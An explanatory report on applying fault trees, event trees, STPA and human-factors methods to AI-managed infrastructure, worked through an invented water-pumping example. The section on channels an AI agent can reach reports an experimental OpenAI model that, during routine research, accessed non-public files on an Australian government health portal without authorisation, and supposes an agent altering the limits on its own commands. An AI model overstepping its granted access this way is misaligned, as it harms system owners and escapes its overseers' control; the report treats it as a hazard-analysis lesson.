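# Hazard analysis of AI-managed infrastructure with fault trees, event trees, STPA and human-factors methods

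## What hazard analysis does and what changes when AI runs the infrastructure

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, before it does. An analyst describes how the parts of a design or working plant fit together, then searches that description for paths to death, damage or loss of service. Engineers developed the main methods for missiles, nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, where learning only from accidents would have killed too many people.

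In AI-managed infrastructure, a learned model advises on or issues the operating commands of an essential service, such as electricity, drinking water, road traffic or cloud computing. A learned model gets its behaviour from being fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Few published hazard analyses cover AI-managed services, so the evidence on how well the methods work comes mostly from nuclear power, aviation, rail and software operations.

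### The basic terms

A loss is an outcome that the analysis exists to prevent, such as death, illness, damage or an outage. At a road junction with traffic lights, the main loss is a collision. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. At the junction, the hazard is that vehicles from two crossing roads have a right to be in the junction at the same time. This does no harm if the roads are empty, as they may be at four in the morning, but it leads to a collision if a lorry and a school bus enter from crossing roads together. Analysts define hazards this way because the people who run the junction control the lights but not which vehicles arrive.

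A part fails when it stops doing what its specification calls for, as when a relay welds shut and a green lamp stays lit. Some failures create hazards and many do no harm, but a hazard can also arise without a failure. A safeguard is a device, rule or person that prevents a hazard or keeps it from leading to a loss. For example, many junctions have a conflict monitor, a separate circuit that sets every signal flashing red if conflicting greens light up together.

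The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, adopts that definition. (Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment.) A dented bumper every month and a crash that kills a busload of people once a century may have the same risk on such a measure, which is one reason to keep the list of hazards separate from the risk estimates.

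### Three theories of how accidents arise

Every method of hazard analysis combines a model of the system, usually a diagram, with a theory of how accidents arise and a search procedure. The theory defines what counts as a cause. The procedure is a fixed order of questions that keeps the analyst from listing only the causes that already came to mind. The theory deserves the most suspicion, because a search tends to find the kinds of cause that its theory covers.

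The oldest theory treats an accident as a chain of failures. At a traffic signal, for example, a relay sticks while the conflict monitor is out of service, and two cars collide. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from one unwanted event, here two conflicting greens, to the combinations of causes that produce it, and joins them with AND and OR. Event tree analysis (ETA) works forwards from one starting event, such as the stuck relay, through the success or failure of each safeguard. Given a probability for each event in the tree, an analyst can calculate the probability of the accident. Both methods suit equipment that wears out and has a failure record. An analyst can add "controller chooses a bad timing" to a tree, but the tree does little to show when or why the controller would do so.

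System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Controllers send commands based on feedback and their model of the process they control. Harm follows when a command does not suit the actual state of that process, whether or not any part has failed. For example, if the detectors at the junction register cars well but bicycles badly, as their data sheet warns, the controller can end a green light while a cyclist is still crossing. STPA helps the analyst find such cases by checking whether each command could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, stopped too soon or applied too long, but it does not estimate their probability.

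Human-factors methods study the work that people and machines share, and treat an accident as a breakdown in how they share it. For example, an operator who has approved two hundred good timing plans in a row has little reason to study the next one. Or a technician bypasses a conflict monitor that trips too often, and nobody tells the night shift. A human-factors analyst asks what made such errors likely, whereas an ordinary inquiry would stop at "operator error". CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its outputs while it is working. Some human-factors methods map tasks and responsibilities without numbers, while human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that a person fails at a defined task.

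### How much authority the AI has

How far the analysis must go depends on what checks the model's output before it reaches the equipment. If the AI only advises, a person decides whether to act on its output. If it acts within fixed limits, it sends commands itself, but a conventional device blocks any command outside a range that engineers have set. If it acts alone, no person or independent device checks its commands.

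Most of the uses that CISA lists are advisory. They include forecasts of when equipment will need maintenance, early warnings of faults, and recommendations to control-room staff. The agencies report that vendors in the electricity sector increasingly build operator-facing models into their devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency.

Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and start motors, sit closer to the equipment. According to CISA, some modern ones run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. This is the closest the guidance comes to documenting AI that acts within limits, and it does not specify how tight those limits are at any given site. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which control passes back to non-AI systems.

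Official sources give examples of AI acting alone but name no operator that has deployed it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of legal examples, describes a traffic control system that analyses incoming data to decide which road users get priority, and does not mention a person approving each decision. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, written for NIST, list agents that respond autonomously to cybersecurity incidents among the systems that infrastructure operators may use.

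The labels describe how a system is designed, and actual use can drift from the design. An operator who has forty seconds to accept or reject a recommendation, and no second source of information, adds very little to the AI's judgement. Active systems may allow even less time. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

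### What a learned component changes

An engineer can read a conventional controller's logic line by line and compare it with a written specification. The designers of a learned model can state a goal, such as shorter queues, and test the result on examples, but nobody has written down what the model should do for every combination of inputs. The model also doesn't give a readable reason for each decision. Researchers are developing tools to explain model outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether these would be adequate for industrial control. The older methods treat a failure as a departure from specification, so an analyst trying to list the model's failures lacks the document that would define them.

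The model's behaviour depends on its training data, and infrastructure data is difficult to work with. Sensors are far apart, and old equipment reports in its own formats. Dangerous states are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from, and CISA names capturing safety-related edge cases as a particular difficulty. When a utility replaces a pump or a city opens a new road, the model meets conditions that its training data did not represent. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy drift, and it can happen without any change to the software.

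A learned component can therefore cause harm even when nothing is broken. Suppose the AI at the junction can set the clearance interval, the few seconds between one road's green and the next. It is trained to cut waiting time, using data from dry months, and chooses an interval that works well on dry roads. On the first icy morning, a driver cannot stop, slides through the end of the amber and collides with cross traffic. Every lamp, detector and processor has worked to specification, and the model has done what its training rewarded. The conflict monitor, installed to guard against a stuck relay, does not trip because no two conflicting greens were lit together. A fixed minimum interval would have prevented the collision if whoever set it had allowed for ice.

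Advice can do the same kind of damage more slowly. CISA urges owners to find out how the number of false alarms a model raises compares with the number of real events it should catch. A detector that checks a pump once an hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm on one per cent of them and catches the only two real faults that year, the operator receives about 90 alarms, of which about 88 are false. A vendor could fairly advertise this detector as 99 per cent accurate, but an operator could reasonably start ignoring its alarms within months.

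The usual remedy for drift is retraining, which in effect installs a new controller. Unlike a replacement relay of the same type, which behaves like the old one, a retrained model may do better on average but worse in some rare case, and an overall accuracy score can hide the difference. CISA advises owners to keep updating their models with fresh operating data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. This is sensible, but it means that a hazard analysis done before an update describes a model that is no longer in use. Some devices with built-in AI also need an internet connection to work, so the vendor may change the model without the owner knowing. The agencies suggest contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain, report any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off.

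### Who requires the analysis

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, but does not prescribe fault trees, STPA or any other method. The high-risk entry for infrastructure, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

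The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Legislators cited late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision. The standards remain a problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management.

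The same amendment changed which AI counts as a safety component. AI counts if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. Lawmakers have in effect written the chain-of-failures theory into the test. The junction controller that shortened its clearance interval did not obviously fail or malfunction, so it is unclear how a regulator would classify it.

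In draft guidelines issued on 19 May 2026, before the amendment became law, the Commission interpreted the category narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that the operator must hold a formal designation as a "critical entity", so the same software can be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another. Systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Operators will want to know whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

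The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights. The Commission does not count a model that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. It accepts, however, that a malfunction could mislead market players and affect grid stability. Hazard analysis is meant to trace such indirect links, but an operator who analyses only legally high-risk systems would leave the forecasting model out.

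In the United States, CISA has issued voluntary guidance that advises owners to add the new failure states AI introduces to their existing safety and incident procedures. The guidance does not name a method for finding those failure states. CISA also advises that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions. NIST is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley announced in April 2026 that the institute would develop a risk-management profile for AI in critical infrastructure.

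US federal agencies have already tried to assess AI risk to infrastructure sector by sector, with poor results. An executive order of October 2023 required the agencies responsible for infrastructure to produce these assessments, the first by January 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined all 17. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none measured both the severity and the likelihood of an event, as NIST's definition of risk requires, and no agency could fully match its countermeasures to its risks. The agencies cited the 90-day deadline among their reasons. The Department of Homeland Security revised its assessment template in August 2024, but the template still did not fully address likelihood, and GAO recommended that the department correct it quickly. President Trump revoked the executive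 order in January 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and the department estimated that it would complete the work by 31 March 2027.

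## Setting the boundary and drawing the system

The federal agencies that GAO reviewed had to assess whole sectors. An analyst usually studies a much smaller system, such as the pumps and pipes that supply one part of a town. Before applying any method, the analyst has to decide which losses count, which hazards lead to them, where the system ends and who does the work. The analyst records these decisions in a drawing of the system, and any method will probably miss causes that involve a person, cable or company left out of the drawing.

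### The water-zone example

This example and all its numbers are invented. A utility pumps drinking water to one district of a town, which it calls a zone. An AI controller sets the speed of the zone's main pumps every five minutes, using a forecast of customers' water use and pressure telemetry (the readings that sensors in the pipes send to the control room). An outside supplier built the controller's model and retrains it every three months.

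A simple, conventional limiter sits between the AI and the main pumps. It rejects any command that would take the measured pressure outside 3 to 6 bar, and the pumps then keep running at the last speed it accepted. The limiter reads the same telemetry as the AI. One operator supervises four such zones and can take over the pumps at any time. A standby pump starts when a separate mechanical switch in the pipe senses that pressure has dropped to 2 bar. The switch uses no telemetry. The minimum safe pressure is 1.5 bar.

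### Losses, hazards and the boundary

In their handbook for newcomers to STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) begin with the people who have a stake in the system. The analyst asks what each group values and turns the answers into losses. Residents want drinkable water, so one loss is contamination of the supply. The fire service wants working hydrants, so another is the loss of firefighting water. The utility also wants a lower electricity bill, and probably bought the AI for that reason. It leaves the bill out of the analysis and records that decision so that nobody later mistakes the omission for an oversight.

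The main hazard is pressure below the safe minimum anywhere in the zone. Water under pressure leaks out through cracks in a pipe, but when the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can come in through the same cracks. Low pressure also reduces the flow from hydrants.

"Pressure sensor fails" is a possible cause of low pressure, not a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes other causes easy to overlook. "Pumps running" does not belong on the list either, because the utility needs the pumps to run. "Unsafe pressure" is too vague because it does not specify which pressures are unsafe. The handbook suggests listing no more than seven to ten hazards. Each hazard can be inverted to give a design constraint. For low pressure, the constraint is that pressure must stay above the minimum throughout the zone, and if it does not, someone must find out and restore it.

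The list of hazards can grow during the analysis. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, starts with four hazards for an online service, such as being unreachable or sending data to unauthorized people. A later step is to identify when returning the software to its previous version would be harmful. One answer was "when the current version is doing no harm", which matched none of the four hazards, so the exercise proposes a fifth, that the service cannot keep to its release schedule. In the water zone, a second hazard is pressure high enough to burst a main, which is why the limiter's band has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

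Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts of the system over which its designers have some control. At a nuclear plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind. The water utility would include the pumps, telemetry, limiter, AI and operator, and leave out the weather, the fires and the customers' taps. The supplier also belongs inside, because the utility has some control over it. The utility cannot inspect the AI's training, but it can set conditions in the contract, as CISA suggests. The electricity grid stays outside, although the analyst still has to assume that it may fail at the worst moment.

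No one person knows the whole system well enough to draw it. The team needs somebody who has used the method before, an operator who works nights, the technician who services the pumps and the mechanical switch, an engineer who looks after the telemetry, and someone from the supplier who knows what data went into the model. The night operator may not admit to silencing alarms in front of the manager who wrote the procedure, so it makes sense to hold some sessions without the manager.

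### Three drawings of the same zone

A component drawing shows the equipment and its connections. In the water zone, pressure sensors send their readings to a single telemetry server, which passes them to the AI controller, the limiter and the operator's screen. The AI's commands pass through the limiter to the main pumps. The standby pump and its mechanical switch are in the same pump house as the main pumps but have no data connections.

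The zone's worst weakness is fairly easy to see in this drawing. Suppose the server freezes and keeps repeating a reading of 5 bar, slightly above the AI's target. The AI slows the pumps a little, and the limiter accepts the change because it calculates that a small step down from 5 bar stays inside the band. Five minutes later the reading is still 5 bar, so the AI slows the pumps again and the limiter accepts again. The operator's screen shows 5 bar throughout while the true pressure falls, and only the mechanical switch responds to the true pressure.

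The component drawing does not show who or what has authority over what. It shows the operator as a screen, if at all. The cable to the supplier looks like any other, although the supplier delivers a new controller through it every three months.

A control structure is arranged by authority, with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run down and feedback runs up. The drawing also includes other information, such as the demand forecast the AI receives. A command arrow means only that the controller can send the command, not that the command will be followed. The table lists the main arrows for the water zone.

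| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Operator and supplier | Staffing, procedures, contract terms | Monthly electricity bill, incident reports |
| Supplier | AI controller | New model versions | Logs of pressure and pump speed |
| Operator | AI controller and main pumps | Take over, set speed, hand back | Measured pressure, low-pressure alarm |
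| AI controller | Main pumps, through the limiter | Set speed | Measured pressure |
| Limiter | Commands to the main pumps | Accept or reject | Measured pressure |
| Mechanical switch | Standby pump | Start | Pressure in the pipe |

Leveson and Thomas check the feedback by asking, for each of a controller's responsibilities, what the controller must know to carry it out and how it would find out. The operator is responsible for taking over when the AI is losing pressure, so she must know the true pressure and whether the AI is coping. In the table, she receives the measured pressure and an alarm, but no message from the limiter. If the limiter rejects twenty commands in a row, the pumps will run at an old speed through the morning peak, and she will not know why the pressure is falling. The table also has no signal to report that the standby pump has started, so that pump could run for a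 week and hide a fault in the main pumps.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the control structure does not normally capture how close components are to one another or how a fire would spread. The table therefore does not show that one flood could stop every pump in the pump house. They also advise labelling arrows with the information rather than the device that carries it, and adding sensors later. As a result, "measured pressure" appears three times in the table without any indication that all three readings come from one server. An analyst can easily fix this by noting beside each feedback arrow which instrument it depends on.

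To build a network of tasks, people and information, the analyst lists tasks, such as watching pressures, answering alarms, servicing pumps and retraining the model, then links each one to the people who do it and the information they need. Suppose a fire crew opens three hydrants on a hot afternoon. The crew phones the control room, and the operator writes the address on a whiteboard. The AI doesn't receive this information, so its forecast is still for an ordinary afternoon. If a main then bursts in another zone, the operator spends the next half hour on the phone to a repair crew, and nobody is watching the other three zones. The control structure doesn't show the operator's workload, because it represents her with the same box however busy she is.

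This network leaves out the physics and much of who has authority over whom. It does not show whether pressure takes two minutes or twenty to fall below the minimum, which decides whether the operator's help can arrive in time. The link between the fire crew and the operator also looks the same whether or not the operator may tell the crew to close a hydrant.

### Errors that spoil the drawing

Analysts tend to draw what they can see on site, so they often leave out the supplier, the retraining process and management. In the water zone, the supplier retrains the model on logs that do not mark the hours when an operator had taken over, so her emergency pump speeds go into the data as if they were normal running. If the supplier could identify those hours and deleted them, the model would never learn from the mornings it handled worst. A drawing that starts at the AI controller shows neither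 problem. Managers see the electricity bill every month but never see how often operators take over, so they might reasonably conclude that one operator could supervise six zones.

Even good engineers often leave feedback out of their designs. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus, a technical writer who helped teach STPA at the company, reports that most developers there design the command path thoughtfully but spend much less time, if any, on the feedback path. One control structure from a real Google analysis had only four boxes, and the team saw at once that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. In one outage, signs of a coming unsafe command had been present for 30 days, but no engineer was monitoring them.

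The level of detail is harder to get right. A single box for "automatic control" in the water-zone drawing could hide what happens when the AI and the limiter disagree, while a box for every valve could make the analysis too long to finish. Holthaus contrasts a data-flow diagram that has 33 boxes and many arrows with the typical control structure at Google, which has 10 to 15 boxes. The usual advice is to start coarse and add detail where a question needs it. In their exercise, Thomas and colleagues first draw an engineer in charge of an online service, then add a rollout manager between the two to control the release of new versions. The water-zone analyst would split "automatic control" into the AI and the limiter and stop there, because splitting the model into its internal layers would add boxes without responsibilities that anyone could check.

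Google's experience suggests this skill takes time to learn. The company began STPA training in 2021 and later ran a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Holthaus reports that two days was too little time to teach people to draw useful ones, and that choosing the right level of abstraction was a major difficulty. The seven participants in the first class brought seven different software systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful comments. Participants made a solid start but still needed practice and expert help.

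A later three-day workshop covered all the steps of STPA. Only about half of those who registered for the first one came, and most attendees did not try the method on their own systems afterward. Google is now building a self-paced version with homework. This account comes from instructors at one company, who are keen on the method and do not report any test of how good the drawings were. The participants were software engineers working on systems they knew. A water utility would be unwise to expect two employees to produce a sound drawing after a short course without an experienced analyst.

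Labeling a command as feedback matters less than beginners fear, since Leveson and Thomas expect a later step of STPA to find the same problem another way. Later steps can also expose a missing feedback arrow. But they start from the controllers in the drawing, so if the supplier has no box, an analyst looking for unsafe control actions has no reason to consider a bad model update.

### Channels an AI agent can reach

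The water-zone controller can output only pump speeds. An AI agent can do far more, because it works on a task over many steps with tools that may let it run programs, open files or visit websites. Suppose the utility replaces its controller with an agent that also writes the shift report. To gather material for the report, the agent gets a login to the utility's file server, where an engineer once stored the limiter's settings. A drawing based only on the agent's assignment, setting speeds and writing a report, would miss the possibility that the agent changes the limits on its own commands.

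A case from June 2026 shows this problem in practice. While training and evaluating an experimental model not intended for public release, OpenAI assigned it a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. The model had difficulty finding the information. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), it then took unauthorised actions and opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company apologised for both the access and its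 handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A drawing of the assigned task would have needed only one command arrow, for a request for published statistics. But the model could reach government websites and act on them in ways that nobody had assigned. Feedback was also poor. OpenAI identified the activity only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier work after a separate incident. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that his government received no notice until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). IT-Online reports that the warning came through a general email address. Albanese also wanted investigators to establish why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His government has since announced that it will require AI companies to report such incidents, according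 to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That requirement would add a feedback arrow to the control structure.

Most of the technical account comes from OpenAI. The model ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products, and the system involved was a statistics portal, which does not control equipment such as pumps. One case also cannot show how often agents behave this way. But the task was routine desk research and nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so an agent's assignment is a poor guide to which systems it might access.

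The two organisations would need different drawings. OpenAI controlled the model and its network access, so its drawing should have included every outside site the model could reach. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no control over OpenAI's training, so for its analyst the agent was part of the environment. The worst-case environment for a public website now includes a persistent automated visitor with no malicious owner.

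For an agent inside the boundary, the analyst should build the list of channels from logins, file permissions and network connections rather than from the job description. The list should also include people the agent can message, since a technician may act on a well-written request. For each channel, the team asks what the agent could change through it and who would notice. The utility can then close the channels the agent does not need, which usually takes less work than analysing them. In the water zone, the utility would do this by moving the limiter's settings to a device the agent cannot reach.

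Such a list covers only the channels somebody knows about. The owners of the Medicare portal presumably did not know that a visitor could reach its internal files. The drawing therefore needs one more arrow, from the agent to everything else on its network, which should stay until an engineer has confirmed by testing that the connection is closed.

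## Building fault trees and event trees

In the component drawing of the water zone, the AI, the limiter and the operator's screen all get their pressure readings from one telemetry server. The drawing shows this weakness, but not how often it would let the pressure fall too far, or whether a second sensor would help more than a better standby pump. An analyst can estimate both with fault trees and event trees, as long as the trees include the shared server.

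Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A US study of reactor accidents, published in 1975, brought event trees into general use. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) was based on a course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and became the leading guide to fault tree analysis. NASA adopted the method late because an early calculation gave the Apollo programme such a poor chance of success that the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for the agency.

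### Working backwards from the hazard

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide fault tree analysis into eight steps, five of which come before the analyst draws the tree. The analyst first states the objective, defines the top event (the unwanted event that the tree explains), sets the scope, chooses the level of detail and agrees ground rules, such as how to name events. The analyst then builds the tree, evaluates it and interprets the result for decision-makers.

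Analysts often get the top event wrong, usually because they did not check it with the person who asked for the analysis. For the water zone, the top event is pressure below 1.5 bar anywhere in the zone, because that is the hazard the utility wants to prevent. "Main pump fails" would be a poor choice, since pressure can also drop when working pumps run at the wrong speed.

The analyst then works down in small steps, asking only for the immediate causes of each event. In the water zone, pressure falls below the minimum because the main pumps deliver too little and the standby pump adds nothing. The main pumps deliver too little because they have broken down or are running too slowly. They run too slowly because the AI ordered a low speed, the limiter accepted it and the operator did not correct it. The analyst then asks why the AI ordered a low speed, and one answer is that its pressure reading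 has stuck high. An analyst who jumped straight from low pressure to a frozen server would have missed the limiter and the operator.

Each "and" or "or" in that account becomes a gate in the tree. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below that gate does. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the level of pumps, valves and identifiable human errors, because a single valve may have over a hundred parts and hardly anyone has failure data for them.

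A full tree for the zone would have branches for burst mains, power cuts and broken pumps. The branch for the stuck reading looks like this:

- Pressure falls below 1.5 bar after a stuck reading (AND)
  - Pressure reading sticks high
  - Limiter accepts unsafe speeds (OR)
    - Hardware fault
    - Wrongly set band
  - Operator fails to correct in time
  - Standby pump fails

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This branch has two minimal cut sets. In the first, the reading sticks, the limiter has a hardware fault, the operator does not correct the speed and the standby pump fails. The second is the same, except that a wrongly set band replaces the hardware fault.

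The number of cut sets grows quickly. Teikari (2014), in *CORSICA Task 4.1 Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a report for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, gives the example of two pumps that feed one tank, either of which is enough on its own. Each pump can fail in four ways, and any failure of one combined with any failure of the other empties the tank, so there are 16 minimal cut sets of two events each. An analyst can learn a lot from such a list even without probabilities. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. If a cut set involves identical parts, such as two valves of the same model, one manufacturing defect could cause both failures.

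If the events under a gate are independent, the analyst can calculate the gate's probability from theirs. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen, which gives the probability that none of them happens, and then subtracts the result from one (the complement rule). In the invented figures for the water zone, the limiter has a hardware fault with probability 0.002 and a wrongly set band with probability 0.008. The probability that it fails for at least one of these reasons is 1 − (0.998 × 0.992) = 0.009984, or about 0.01.

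Analysts often just add the cut sets' probabilities, which gives almost the same answer when those probabilities are small. If every basic event in Teikari's example has a probability of 0.01, each cut set has a probability of 0.0001, and the 16 together come to 0.0016. Teikari's report gives 0.148, which this sum shows is nearly a hundred times too high.

### Working forwards from the stuck reading

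An event tree works in the opposite direction, from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. The analyst chooses the event, estimates how often it happens, and lists the safeguards in the order they would act. The path splits at each safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch. The analyst calculates each path's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path, then adds up the frequencies of the paths that end in the same outcome.

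Suppose the pressure reading sticks high 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The limiter should then reject unsafe speeds. If it does not, the operator should notice and take over. If she does not, the standby pump should start.

Each branch needs a probability. The utility may have test records in which the standby pump failed to start 2 times in 100, which gives 0.02. The probability that the operator fails to correct the speed in time is 0.1, which would come from human reliability analysis. For the limiter, the analyst uses a small fault tree. Its top event, "limiter accepts unsafe speeds", has a probability of about 0.01, so 0.01 goes on the failure branch and 0.99 on the success branch. Large nuclear studies combine the two methods in the same way, using event trees for the sequences and fault trees for the safeguards.

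If all the safeguards fail independently, the hazard occurs 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.000004 times a year, or once in 250,000 years. A manager who saw that figure would have good reason to spend the safety budget elsewhere.

### One false reading defeats two safeguards

The multiplication is valid only if each number is the probability of failure given everything that has already gone wrong on that path. The limiter's probability of failure is 0.01 when it receives the true pressure. But this path begins with a false reading from the server that the limiter shares with the AI, so the limiter accepts each small cut in speed. Its probability of failure on this path is 1, even though its hardware is sound and its band is correct.

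The operator's screen and low-pressure alarm depend on the same reading, but she might still learn of the low pressure from a resident who phones to complain about a weak shower, or from a repair crew that reads a gauge in the street. The analyst therefore raises the operator's probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5. The standby pump's probability of failure stays at 0.02 because its mechanical switch senses the pressure in the pipe.

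With the same equipment, the hazard now occurs 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. This is 500 times the earlier estimate, with a factor of 100 from the limiter and a factor of 5 from the operator.

| What ends the sequence | Times a year if all safeguards are independent | Times a year with the shared reading |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter rejects the unsafe speeds | 0.198 | 0 |
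| Operator corrects in time | 0.0018 | 0.1 |
| Standby pump restores the pressure | 0.000196 | 0.098 |
| Nothing does, and the hazard occurs | 0.000004 | 0.002 |

The utility could check which column is more accurate, without waiting for a disaster, by counting how often a stuck reading starts the standby pump. This would happen about once in 5,000 years if the safeguards were independent, but about once in 10 years with the shared reading. A single such start in the pump's history would be strong evidence against the independent version, but the zone as drawn has no signal to report that the pump has started.

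The minimal cut sets also change. A stuck reading is now enough to defeat the limiter, so the smallest set has three events: the reading sticks, the operator does not correct the speed, and the standby pump fails. The old four-event sets would still cause the hazard, but they are no longer minimal. Limiter failure appears in no minimal cut set for this fault, so better limiter hardware would not help against it.

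Fault tree software can do this simplification automatically, but only if the same event has the same name wherever it appears. If three engineers build the branches separately and label one frozen server "AI input stuck", "limiter input wrong" and "display frozen", the software will treat it as three independent events and multiply their probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that inconsistent names can make a single failure look like a double one, and that it is hard to rename events in a finished tree without making errors.

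The stuck reading is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. Adding more copies of a part gives little protection against such causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues take three identical components, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand, and a system that fails only if all three do. The probability that all three fail independently is one in a billion. If one per cent of each component's failures come from a cause that also disables the other two, such as a flaw from the same factory, the probability of system failure is one in 100,000, 10,000 times higher. Analysts estimate that percentage from records of how often similar parts failed together.

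They recommend adding such an allowance wherever a system has redundant, identical, active components (parts that move or change state, such as pumps and motor-driven valves). The rule is sensible for valves, but applying it would not have revealed the problem in the water zone, because a limiter and a human operator are very different safeguards that share only their source of information. An analyst of an AI-managed system should therefore also list what each safeguard depends on, including sensors, servers, power, software suppliers and maintenance crews, and look for anything that appears more than once.

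### What the numbers are good for

Once the dependencies are in the tree, an analyst can rank the safeguards by assuming each one fails in turn and recalculating the hazard's frequency. If the standby pump fails, the hazard occurs 0.1 times a year, 50 times more often than before. If the operator misses the problem, the frequency only doubles, to 0.004 times a year. If the limiter fails, the frequency stays the same. The utility should therefore worry much more about a missed test of the standby pump than about the age of the limiter.

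If the limiter had its own pressure sensor, its failure probability on this path would drop back to 0.01. By the same arithmetic, the hazard would then occur 0.00002 times a year, a hundredth of the present figure. This again assumes independence. Suppose one technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge, so that the limiter's sensor is also wrong in 5 per cent of cases. The limiter's failure probability is then about 0.06, and the hazard occurs about 0.00012 times a year. The separate sensor still provides most of its benefit, and using a second gauge to calibrate it would recover much of the rest.

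Trees are also the usual way to compare a design with a numerical target. Suppose the utility will accept this hazard once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year. The calculation that assumes independence gives a frequency 250 times lower than the target, while the corrected one gives twice the target. The corrected result depends on the operator's 0.5, which is little more than a guess, and at 0.25 the zone would exactly meet the target. The ranking is less sensitive to this figure, since the limiter needs its own sensor whichever value is right. Analysts can test this sensitivity more thoroughly by drawing each input at random from a range and recalculating the tree thousands of times.

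A very small calculated probability is a reason to recheck the fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" because they generally show that the analyst has missed more likely causes of the top event. Vesely and colleagues had made the broader point in 1981 that a decision based on a badly wrong model of the system will also be badly wrong.

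### Causes that stay out of the tree

A fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge. For a system run by software, the omitted causes may well matter more than those in the tree.

Wrong requirements are easy to miss because every part does what its specification calls for. Suppose a fire crew opens several hydrants and the pressure drops to 2.6 bar. The AI tries to raise the pump speed in cautious steps, the first of which would bring the pressure up to 2.8 bar. But the engineer programmed the limiter to reject any command if the predicted pressure is outside 3 to 6 bar, so it rejects this step and the next attempt. The main pumps stay at their old speed although the zone needs more water. The event tree still counts this as a success because the limiter rejected the command.

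The branches of an event tree don't show timing. They show only whether the operator corrects the speed in time, so a single probability covers both a pressure drop that takes an hour and one that takes ten minutes because hydrants are open. An analyst can draw a separate tree for each case, but has to know beforehand that the difference matters.

Feedback loops cause a more technical problem. If a controller's failure can disable a pump and the pump's failure can disable the controller, a tree that included both links would make the controller's failure a cause of itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops by counting only the internal failures of each part. In the water zone, the harm develops through the loop, as the AI keeps slowing the pumps in response to a frozen reading. A tree reduces this to one event, "AI orders low speed", so it does not show that a simple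 rule, such as handing over to the operator after three commands with no visible effect, would stop the process early.

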